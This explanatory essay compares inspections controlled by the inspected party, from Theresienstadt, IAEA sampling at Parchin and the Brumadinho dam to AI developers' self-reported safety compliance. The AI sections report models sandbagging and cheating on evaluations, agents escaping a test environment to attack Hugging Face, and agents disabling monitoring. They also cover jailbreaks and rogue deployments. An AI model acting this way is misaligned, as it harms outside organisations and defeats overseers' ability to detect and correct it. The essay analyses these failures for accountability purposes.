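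By August 1922 the ARA was feeding over 10 million people a day, with a few hundred Americans and up to 120,000 Russian employees. Much of the evidence about how much food it lost comes from its own archive, so it does not prove that losses were small. But ARA staff could enter a kitchen, count the meals and compare them with the stock, which WFP's monitors in North Korea could not do freely. The ARA's terms could not control what the Soviet government did with its own harvest, and late in 1922, while the ARA was still feeding children, the government began exporting grain.

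### The case for accepting poor monitoring

Few recipients can offer terms like those of Riga, and hungry people cannot wait while diplomats negotiate visas. If officials steal 30 of every 100 sacks, the other 70 still feed people who would get nothing if the agency left. Some stolen grain also reaches hungry people through markets, where the extra supply lowers prices. In *Cutting off food aid to North Korea would have disastrous consequences*, Lee argues that monitoring in North Korea has helped food reach the most vulnerable and reduce malnutrition, despite the known risk of diversion.

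Suspending aid to win better terms can therefore deprive recipients of more food than the new terms save. If an agency sends 100,000 tonnes a month and loses 30% of it to diversion, a five-month suspension deprives recipients of 350,000 tonnes. If the new terms cut the loss to 10%, recipients gain 20,000 tonnes a month and need almost 18 months to make up the shortfall. If the original loss was 60%, the suspension deprives them of 200,000 tonnes, and the same terms make that up in four months. The decision depends heavily on the rate of diversion, which poor monitoring leaves unknown.

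Tonnes of aid are also an incomplete measure, because a person who starves during the suspension does not benefit from later deliveries. About 20 million Ethiopians relied on the food aid that stopped in 2023. However, stolen aid may prolong the violence that made people hungry if grain feeds an army or dollars reach an intelligence service. This concern is stronger for the dollars Syria gained through its exchange rate than for North Korean maize, because a government can spend hard currency on anything.

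Agencies that never leave also weaken their own bargaining position. A government that expects aid to continue whatever it does has little reason to open a warehouse to inspectors. If one charity leaves because it is denied access and another takes its place, the government loses nothing. Donors can bargain better if they agree on minimum terms, but each will be under pressure to abandon those terms when people start dying.

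An agency that accepts poor access can still compare its partners' reports with other sources, which USAID failed to do in Ethiopia. It can also tell donors which sites it could not visit and how much money it exchanged at official rates. When asked for the exchange figures during the research for the CSIS estimate, five UN agencies and the UN's humanitarian office either did not reply or did not provide them.

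## Inspections arranged by the party inspected

North Korea's government restricted WFP's monitors, but other inspected parties have controlled more of the inspection. The Nazi authorities at Theresienstadt planned a Red Cross visit in detail, including the route. Iraq limited nuclear inspectors to the sites it had declared, and Iranian staff collected samples at a military site for inspectors. Brazilian prosecutors allege that the mining company Vale replaced engineers who would not certify a dam.

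### Theresienstadt, June 1944

Theresienstadt was a fortress town in occupied Czechoslovakia where the Nazis imprisoned Jews, most of whom they later deported to be murdered. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sent parcels there and from September 1942 asked to visit to check that the parcels reached the right people, but the Germans refused.

According to a history on the ICRC's blog, the Nazi authorities postponed the visit five times during 22 months of negotiation and used the time to improve the ghetto's appearance. In May 1944 they also deported about 7,500 prisoners to Auschwitz, which made the ghetto look less crowded. Holocaust.cz's *Embellishment and the visit of the International Committee of the Red Cross* adds that the authorities checked the whole route several times, ordered prisoners to wear their best clothes and banned disabled people from the streets.

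Three visitors inspected Theresienstadt on 23 June 1944. Two were Danish officials, who came because the Germans had deported several hundred Danish Jews there. The third was Maurice Rossel, a doctor who had worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross since February. Nazi officials stayed with him throughout, and the only prisoner he could speak to was Paul Eppstein, the head of the Jewish council, who gave a welcome speech.

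The ICRC also announced its visits to prisoner-of-war camps, which gave their commanders time to prepare. It normally compensated by insisting on private interviews with prisoners, but it visited Theresienstadt without holding any.

Rossel wrote his report in the format he had learned for prisoner-of-war camps, with headings such as housing, food and medical care, and found conditions acceptable. He also wrote that prisoners were not normally sent on from Theresienstadt, although the Germans had already deported tens of thousands of people from the town. Comparing past arrivals and deaths with the current population would have shown that his claim was false, but the report contains no such check.

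The ICRC's history argues that Rossel knew the visit was a sham. In his report, he repeatedly expressed astonishment and noted that the town had food unavailable in Prague. He took 38 photographs, including five of a fire drill and one of a concert where many of the audience are looking towards the camera instead of the orchestra. The photographs are weak evidence that he knew, since people often look at a photographer. Hints of irony are also of little use to a reader who has only the report. Rossel told the film-maker Claude Lanzmann in 1979 that he still stood by the report, according to a summary of the interview in Oorlogsbronnen's *Maurice Rossel*.

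The ICRC did not publish his impressions. Jewish Virtual Library's *ICRC Won't Release Impressions of Theresienstadt* summarises a September 1944 message in which a US official in Switzerland explained why. The committee thought the Germans might use the impressions for propaganda, and it feared that upsetting the Nazis would limit its work. It had accepted the visit partly because it might have lost access to other camps by refusing.

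The Germans made a propaganda film in Theresienstadt that summer and deported about 18,000 more prisoners to Auschwitz in the autumn. The historian Miroslav Kárný argued that Rossel's report did further harm. The SS had kept some earlier deportees alive in a "family camp" at Auschwitz, apparently in case the Red Cross asked to see them. Once Rossel had described Theresienstadt as the prisoners' final destination, the ICRC had less reason to ask. In July the SS murdered most of the people still in the family camp, though nobody can show that a request would have saved them.

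### Iraq before 1991 and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks such promises, sent inspectors to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year. They compared the reactor fuel there with Iraq's records. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists in other buildings at the centre were secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq also built a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya that it never declared.

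In November 1990 the inspectors checked the fuel again and correctly found nothing missing, although Iraq was by then planning to use it in a weapon. The inspections had established only that declared material was accounted for, but many governments took this as reassurance about Iraq's whole nuclear programme.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any site in the country, and they uncovered its nuclear weapons programme within months. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots while inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away.

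The IAEA already had the power to request special inspections of undeclared places, but it had never used it to look for hidden work. It also had little information about where to look. To deal with both problems, in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards.

| | Earlier safeguards | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Nuclear material and the facilities that hold it | Also uranium mines, related research, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and every building on a nuclear site |
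| Where inspectors routinely go | Agreed points in declared facilities | Any place on a nuclear site, and other locations to resolve questions or take environmental samples |
| Notice | Usually between 24 hours and a week | 24 hours, or two hours for another building on a site they are already visiting |

The wider declarations give inspectors more to compare. If one country reports exporting a special pump and the buyer never mentions it, the agency has a reason to ask where the pump went.

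The protocol binds only states that accept it, and they can leave. Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 but stopped in February 2006. The protocol also allows "managed access", which lets a state protect secrets, for instance by covering equipment unrelated to the inspectors' question.

These powers later helped the agency find evidence in Iran. From November 2018, satellite images showed scraping and landscaping at a site where the agency suspected undeclared nuclear work. Its inspectors went there under the protocol in February 2019 and still found particles of processed uranium (IAEA, 2021). The agency could not tell from the particles what Iran had done with the material, but it could now ask Iran specific questions.

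### Parchin, 2015

The IAEA had less access at Parchin, an Iranian military complex. Other governments had told the agency that Iran installed a large steel cylinder there in 2000, built to contain explosions of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. Such a chamber could help engineers test how the core of a nuclear weapon compresses, without a nuclear explosion. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives.

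The IAEA asked to visit in February 2012 and waited more than three and a half years for access. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that satellite images from that period showed Iran had covered the main building, altered its walls and roof, demolished five other structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

In July 2015, alongside its nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency see the building at Parchin and have samples from it. In August, the Associated Press reported that Iran would inspect the site itself. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, replied that this misrepresented the arrangements. He called them technically sound but said that he had a legal duty to keep them secret (*Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin*, 2015).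 Outsiders therefore had to judge the procedure largely from the agency's description of it.

Iranian staff took the samples in September by wiping surfaces with cloths. Tero Varjoranta, the IAEA's head of safeguards, listed 12 elements of the process, such as choosing the spots, supplying the kits and keeping continuous surveillance, and said that Iran had taken part in only one. He added that the agency had cooperated in this way with more than 40 states and that any break in custody would have meant starting again (*Remarks by IAEA Deputy Director General Tero Varjoranta*, 2015).

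Critics objected that no inspector was present when Iran took the samples at Parchin. The Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site* says that inspectors directed the sampling but were not physically there. A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation confirmed their absence, the Jordan Times reported. According to a summary of Erdbrink and Sanger (2015), in *Iran Submits Samples from Parchin to IAEA*, the IAEA watched through video and still cameras and tracked positions by GPS.

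Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argues in *Environmental Sampling in Iran* (2016) that sampling by the host need not compromise the result if inspectors are present, keep the technicians in direct sight, film them, provide the kits and seal the bags. He also gives a legitimate reason for the practice, which is that inspectors sometimes carry nuclear traces on their clothes from earlier visits elsewhere. The agency's conditions were less strict, with cameras replacing the direct presence he described. Whether the cameras were an adequate substitute depends on details the agency kept secret, such as whether a technician could ever have moved a cloth out of view.

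The laboratory stage left Iran less room to interfere. According to Rauf, the agency's usual practice is to remove identifying labels, analyse one set of cloths itself and send two or three more sets to laboratories picked at random from a network of 18 in nine countries. It accepts a finding only if the results match.

The laboratories found no explosive compounds or related chemicals that would have supported Iran's claim that it had stored chemicals there. Iranian staff could have added such traces if they had been free to tamper with the cloths, so the result is some evidence that they did not. It is weaker evidence against Iran's claim, because the building work might have removed traces of stored chemicals too. The agency also obtained new satellite images, which supported earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in 2000, and concluded that the evidence did not support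 Iran's claim.

The samples also contained two particles of processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. US officials told Solomon (2016) that the particles were consistent with their view of a past weapons programme but proved nothing by themselves. They thought it possible but unlikely that somebody had carried the particles in or that the particles came from depleted uranium in conventional weapons. The agency's description of the uranium as natural also counts against the second explanation.

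FDD (2016), a memo from a Washington think tank critical of the nuclear deal, stresses both the remote sampling and the demolition. The demolition probably did more damage to verification. The building was empty and recently refurbished when Amano entered it on 20 September 2015, so inspectors taking their own samples would have had to swab the same clean walls. The IAEA concluded that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there.

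### The Brumadinho dam, 2019

Vale's dam near Brumadinho held mining waste above the company's offices and canteen. It collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months earlier, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared it stable. Brazilian mines had to submit a stability declaration twice a year, and a dam without one had to stop operating.

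The dispute is about the safety factor, which is the strength holding a dam in place divided by the forces pushing it toward failure. At 1.0 the dam is on the point of collapse. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated 1.09 for liquefaction, in which wet mining waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. Experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3.

Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais allege that other engineers had already raised doubts. They say the firm Potamos calculated a safety factor of about 1.06 in 2017, and that Vale then turned to TÜV SÜD for the dam's safety review. They also allege that another firm, Tractebel, refused to sign a stability declaration in September 2018, and that Vale had TÜV SÜD sign one instead. In January 2020 the prosecutors charged 16 people from Vale and TÜV SÜD with intentional homicide.

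The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022), which can sue companies for misleading investors, similarly accused Vale of manipulating safety audits and obtaining fraudulent stability certificates from 2016 onwards. NYU Law's summary of the case includes the allegation that Vale removed auditors and firms that threatened its ability to get the declarations. In March 2023, Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the case, which ended the lawsuit without a trial of these allegations.

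In 2022, Brazil's Comptroller General, a federal anti-corruption office, found that Vale had given the mining regulator false information, including a positive stability declaration that should have been negative. It fined Vale about 86 million reais (roughly $17 million). Vale disputed the decision. Separately, Vale agreed in 2021 to provide 37.7 billion reais (about $7 billion) for repairs and compensation in Minas Gerais.

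TÜV SÜD's liability remains undecided. In Munich, 1,456 relatives and survivors and two municipalities are seeking more than €600 million from the parent company. Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that their case cites internal documents from May 2018, in which TÜV SÜD employees warned that the firm could lose contracts with Vale if it refused the certificate. If the court accepts the documents, they will be unusually direct evidence that the certifier was thinking about future business. They would not show whether the engineers knowingly signed a false certificate or persuaded themselves that a safety factor of 1.09 was enough.

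The company denies legal responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the declarations followed Brazilian law and technical standards, and that the parent took no part in them. It also points out that officials who inspected the dam in November 2018 reported no safety problems. That inspection is weak evidence that the dam was stable, because an inspector on the surface could easily have missed the danger. An expert panel commissioned by Vale's lawyers later found that the dam had shown no apparent signs of distress before it liquefied.

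A court-appointed expert will judge whether 1.09 was sufficient, according to Folhapress' *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026). The court began hearing TÜV SÜD engineers on 2 December 2026. A ruling should come in 2027, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

The criminal cases have moved slowly. German prosecutors have investigated a TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 but, by May 2026, had not decided whether to charge him, and the time limit may run out. *Brumadinho* (Costa, 2026) reports that a high court in Brazil considered requests in June 2026 that could invalidate the prosecution there. Certifiers who expect consequences this slow and uncertain have less reason to refuse a valuable client.

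### Warning signs of a controlled inspection

People involved in these inspections could see several signs at the time that the inspected party was controlling them. Each sign can have an innocent cause, so none proves deception, but a verifier can often test whether the cause is innocent.

| Sign | Case | Possible innocent reason | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed route | Theresienstadt | Safety or security | Ask on the day to enter a different building |
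| Long notice or repeated delay | Theresienstadt and Parchin | Slow negotiations | Compare images or records from before and after the request |
| No private interviews | Theresienstadt | A need for interpreters | Bring an interpreter and ask to talk out of earshot |
| A list of sites written by the host | Iraq | The agreement covers only those sites | Check the list against trade records and satellite images |
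| Samples taken by the host | Parchin | Fear of contamination | Choose the spots, watch the sampling and seal the bags |
| A replaced inspector | Brumadinho, allegedly | Price or routine rotation | Ask the previous firm what it found and why it left |

An inspector also learns something from a refusal. If the guards at Theresienstadt had stopped Rossel from turning into an unplanned street, he could have reported that as a fact without accusing his hosts of anything. Testing for coached testimony is harder, because prisoners may fear punishment after the visitor leaves. Rossel would have endangered prisoners by pressing them to contradict the SS in front of its officers.

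Some of the people who needed to see the signs had less access to them than others. The ICRC knew about the postponements and the missing interviews before it received Rossel's report. Anyone who bought satellite images could see the work at Parchin. At Brumadinho, the people in the canteen below the dam had no easy way to learn that other engineers had calculated a lower safety factor or refused to sign.

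### When controlled access still yields evidence

The inspection at Parchin is the best evidence that a host can handle the samples without determining the result. The IAEA says it chose where to sample, supplied the equipment, watched the sampling remotely and controlled the samples afterwards. It also had satellite images that Iran could not edit. These protections would have been weaker if Iran had supplied the instruments.

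Physical traces that are hard to remove help inspectors. Rauf argues that no state can be confident of erasing every trace of nuclear material from a place where it was used. The 2019 visit supports this, since inspectors found uranium at a site that someone had apparently tried to clean. At Parchin, however, the alterations and the long delay left only two particles for inspectors to find, and the question remained unresolved. A finding that contradicts the host is therefore much stronger evidence than a failure to find anything.

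Controlled access in Iraq let inspectors fully check only one claim, the amount of declared fuel, which they could count and Iraq could not easily fake. Their reports were misleading only when readers applied them to buildings the inspectors had never entered.

Rossel's inspection of Theresienstadt met almost none of these conditions. He had no physical test that could contradict what he was shown, no independent witness and no freedom to leave the route. The restrictions on his visit were the most reliable things he could report.

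The stability declaration for the Brumadinho dam was less informative than the calculation behind it. The declaration described the dam only as "stable", but TÜV SÜD had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, which put the dam's strength just 9% above the point of failure, even on assumptions that prosecutors consider too generous.

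## AI developers' reports on their own compliance

AI developers' system cards show more of the work behind their conclusions than the Brumadinho stability declaration did. The cards often include dozens of test results, but the developer still decides which tests to run and what to leave out.

Developers' main compliance claims are that a model is below a danger threshold in their safety framework, that they ran the required tests, that safeguards were in place before release, and that they reported incidents.

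| Claim | Main evidence | Who holds it | Could an outsider detect a false claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is below a danger threshold | Test results and staff judgements | Mostly the developer | Sometimes, by testing the released model |
| The developer ran the required tests | Dated logs showing which model checkpoint it tested | The developer, and any outside evaluator it used | Rarely |
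| Safeguards were in place before release | Software settings and monitoring records | The developer | Often for safeguards that users meet, rarely for internal ones |
| The developer reported its incidents | Logs of what its AI agents did | The developer and sometimes the victim | Only if a victim or an insider comes forward |

An outsider who finds a dangerous ability that the developer denied has good evidence against the denial, but one who finds nothing may have lacked the skill or computing power to bring the ability out.

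Claims about tests are harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers a coding model, reports that the company ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of hacking web applications, because of technical problems. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, readers would probably never have known.

Users can test some safeguards themselves. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and that automated monitors send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. Anyone with an account can test the refusals, but customers cannot see how OpenAI monitors the copies of the model that its own staff use.

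### Tracing one claim to its evidence

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI released as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model this good at hacking might also be able to sabotage research inside the company or copy itself to computers outside it. But OpenAI concluded that its framework did not require special safeguards against these risks, because it believed the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

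In the system card, OpenAI writes that it does "not yet have evidence" that the model has the necessary autonomy. It also admits that it has no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relies on tests of related abilities as proxies. It names one, TerminalBench, but gives no score for it. OpenAI later added that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion, but the card does not include their reasoning on this point.

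Other results in the card are mixed. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 hacking scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI described the results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it, and in Irregular's other tests it often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions.

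Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Apollo did not report sandbagging on tests of autonomy, but the behaviour makes it harder to show through testing that a model lacks an ability.

OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. For autonomy, it accepted a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If it had required proof of absence for autonomy too, its proxy tests would probably not have been enough.

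The claim may have been true, but without a threshold, outsiders had no agreed level of autonomy to test it against.

### The Midas Project's complaint

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, and OpenAI's reply. The group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. A month earlier, California's disclosure law had made such frameworks binding on the companies that wrote them.

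The dispute is partly about what the framework meant. The Midas Project read it as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It acknowledged in the system card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest the Midas Project's reading. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

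OpenAI had published its interpretation with the model, five days before Nolan's article, so the interpretation was not a response to the press. But OpenAI had not amended the framework before the release. The company wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model.

The dispute is also about whether the model had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that the company could not prove its successor lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI replied that the model had completed its full testing and governance process.

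The answer matters because OpenAI also admitted in the card that it was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It wrote that this monitoring could not prevent harm, as adequate safeguards for internal use would have to. If the Midas Project's interpretation is right, OpenAI's description of its monitoring is strong evidence of a breach. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

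### Scoring developers on their commitments

In August 2025, Jennifer Wang and three co-authors used a detailed rubric to score 16 AI companies' public disclosures against the eight voluntary commitments the companies had made to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the parameters of a trained model). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

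A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since it may have had good security and kept the details private. A high score may overstate compliance, because it can rest on the company's own statement that it ran a test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. No company did better than a C+ in the December 2025 edition. The panel used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so its grades also depend partly on self-reports.

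Such scores can show which companies disclose the least, but not how many of the disclosures are false.

### Incidents that came to light through others

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They cited a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said OpenAI had not noticed the hacking for a week.

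If OpenAI's account is true, it could not have reported the breach at first because it had not yet discovered it. During those days, the company could have said in good faith that its agents were contained when they were not.

More incidents emerged over the following months. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, access to an Australian government health database, a false report to Philadelphia police, and a bypassed paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. The groups write that the number of events reportedly under investigation rose from dozens to hundreds and then thousands. They rely on press reports, and many of the events may be trivial.

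Some of these incidents took a long time to become public. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The advocacy groups cite press reports from 23 September about an Australian intrusion, apparently the same one.

Victims are valuable witnesses because they hold records that the developer can't edit. But they can't be relied on to notice an attack. Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed an attack by hundreds of agents, whereas a small library might never notice a single agent copying its files.

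Employees can reveal what victims cannot see, such as warnings that managers ignored. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their warning is an informed forecast and does not identify a particular false report.

Rival laboratories have helped outsiders mostly by reporting on their own models. TRT Haber's *California, Hugging Face saldırısı nedeniyle OpenAI'a dava açtı* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed attacks by their own models. A developer with similar models that reports no incidents should therefore expect questions about how thoroughly it has looked for them.

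### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026. The state makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. This claim covers allegedly misleading statements about the safety of OpenAI's development and testing, and its agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second claim, public nuisance, concerns the danger from the testing itself.

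The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources.

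To prove that the statements were misleading, California has to compare them with what OpenAI did. The statements are public, but most of the evidence about OpenAI's conduct is in the company's logs and internal messages. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. This testimony is consistent with the state's claim of weak oversight, but it describes the industry rather than this test.

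OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The complaint about unequal treatment is reasonable, but it does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards.

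No court has ruled on either claim. California is asking a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each defendant up to $2,500 per violation. If the court found 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly deter a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a violation. An order to surrender profits or change how it tests models might also cost OpenAI much more than $400,000.

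OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Their severity could vary widely. Still, the number shows that a developer may know a lot that readers of its system cards do not.

### What developers have disclosed against themselves

OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the count of 80 incidents, even though it did so to an investigator with subpoena power. It has also published damaging facts about its models and safeguards. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges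 it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in safeguards.

The October disclosure also weakens a claim OpenAI made in February. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI cited its internal monitoring as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave. That claim could still be true, because the agents that disabled monitoring may have run on later models. But finding few problems through monitoring is poor evidence of good behaviour if the agents may be able to switch the monitoring off.

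The same system card contains several adverse findings about the safeguards against misuse. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of prohibited requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the institute obtained prohibited answers to about 78% of the requests in a test set that OpenAI supplied. The card also reports that Apollo scored the model at 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for its predecessor.

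Readers have good reason to believe OpenAI's test results, because the company had little to gain by inventing jailbreaks of its own model and the findings are too serious to have been included for show. OpenAI released the model anyway, having judged that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay and that its other safeguards reduced the risk enough. Readers have less reason to trust that judgement, because OpenAI wanted to sell the model.

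According to Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing for its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies have a legal reason to list every serious risk in such filings, since investors may sue over an omission. The warning is therefore weaker evidence of candour than disclosing a failed test that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

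## The terms on which outsiders have evaluated AI developers

Outside evaluators have tested some of the claims in developers' system cards, usually on terms that the developer set or had to agree to. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's usual terms. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offered all of them money or free use of its models, whatever they found, though some declined.

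The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with this description treated both results from unreleased models and the terms of the contract as confidential. An evaluator might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers what OpenAI had not allowed it to do. One excerpt did let researchers publish results from a version that was already public.

### Evaluations before a model's release

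METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, without payment and under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without guardrails. METR could read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI also answered questions about its practices.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of its estimates robust.

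The outside evaluator still concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion depended partly on the developer's own measurements.

METR was also reassured that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed incidents and reported them internally, so it reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. This is reasonable if OpenAI shared all the incidents that mattered, which METR could not check from outside. METR warned that future models might appear better behaved because they had learned to evade monitoring, and that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule this out.

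OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and it says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. However, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that were based on non-public information, METR wrote that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". Readers can't tell from published reports how often a developer has blocked conclusions in this way, because a blocked report may never appear.

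METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without payment in September 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, but METR approved the final version. METR examined whether the model could speed up AI research, but did not assess its *alignment*, meaning whether its behaviour follows the goals and limits its developer intended.

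Developers also control how long evaluators have. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A short deadline makes a dangerous ability easier to miss, even if no one distorts a finding.

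### METR's report on four companies

METR had more editorial freedom under the agreements behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

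METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined, received a damaging private report and left, readers could not have known. This has the same effect as auditor shopping, because the public sees only the results of companies that stayed. METR may have needed to offer this option to persuade companies to join, but the option makes the report poor evidence about the whole industry.

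The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed some interesting details that supported its key claims, and that the text does not specifically note these removals.

METR was unusually open about its incentives. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and says this affected both the exit option and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. An evaluator has little to gain by inventing such admissions, so they are good evidence that dependence affected the text. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims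 is often sound editing. But without comparisons, a company with poor safeguards had less reason to worry about its reputation.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

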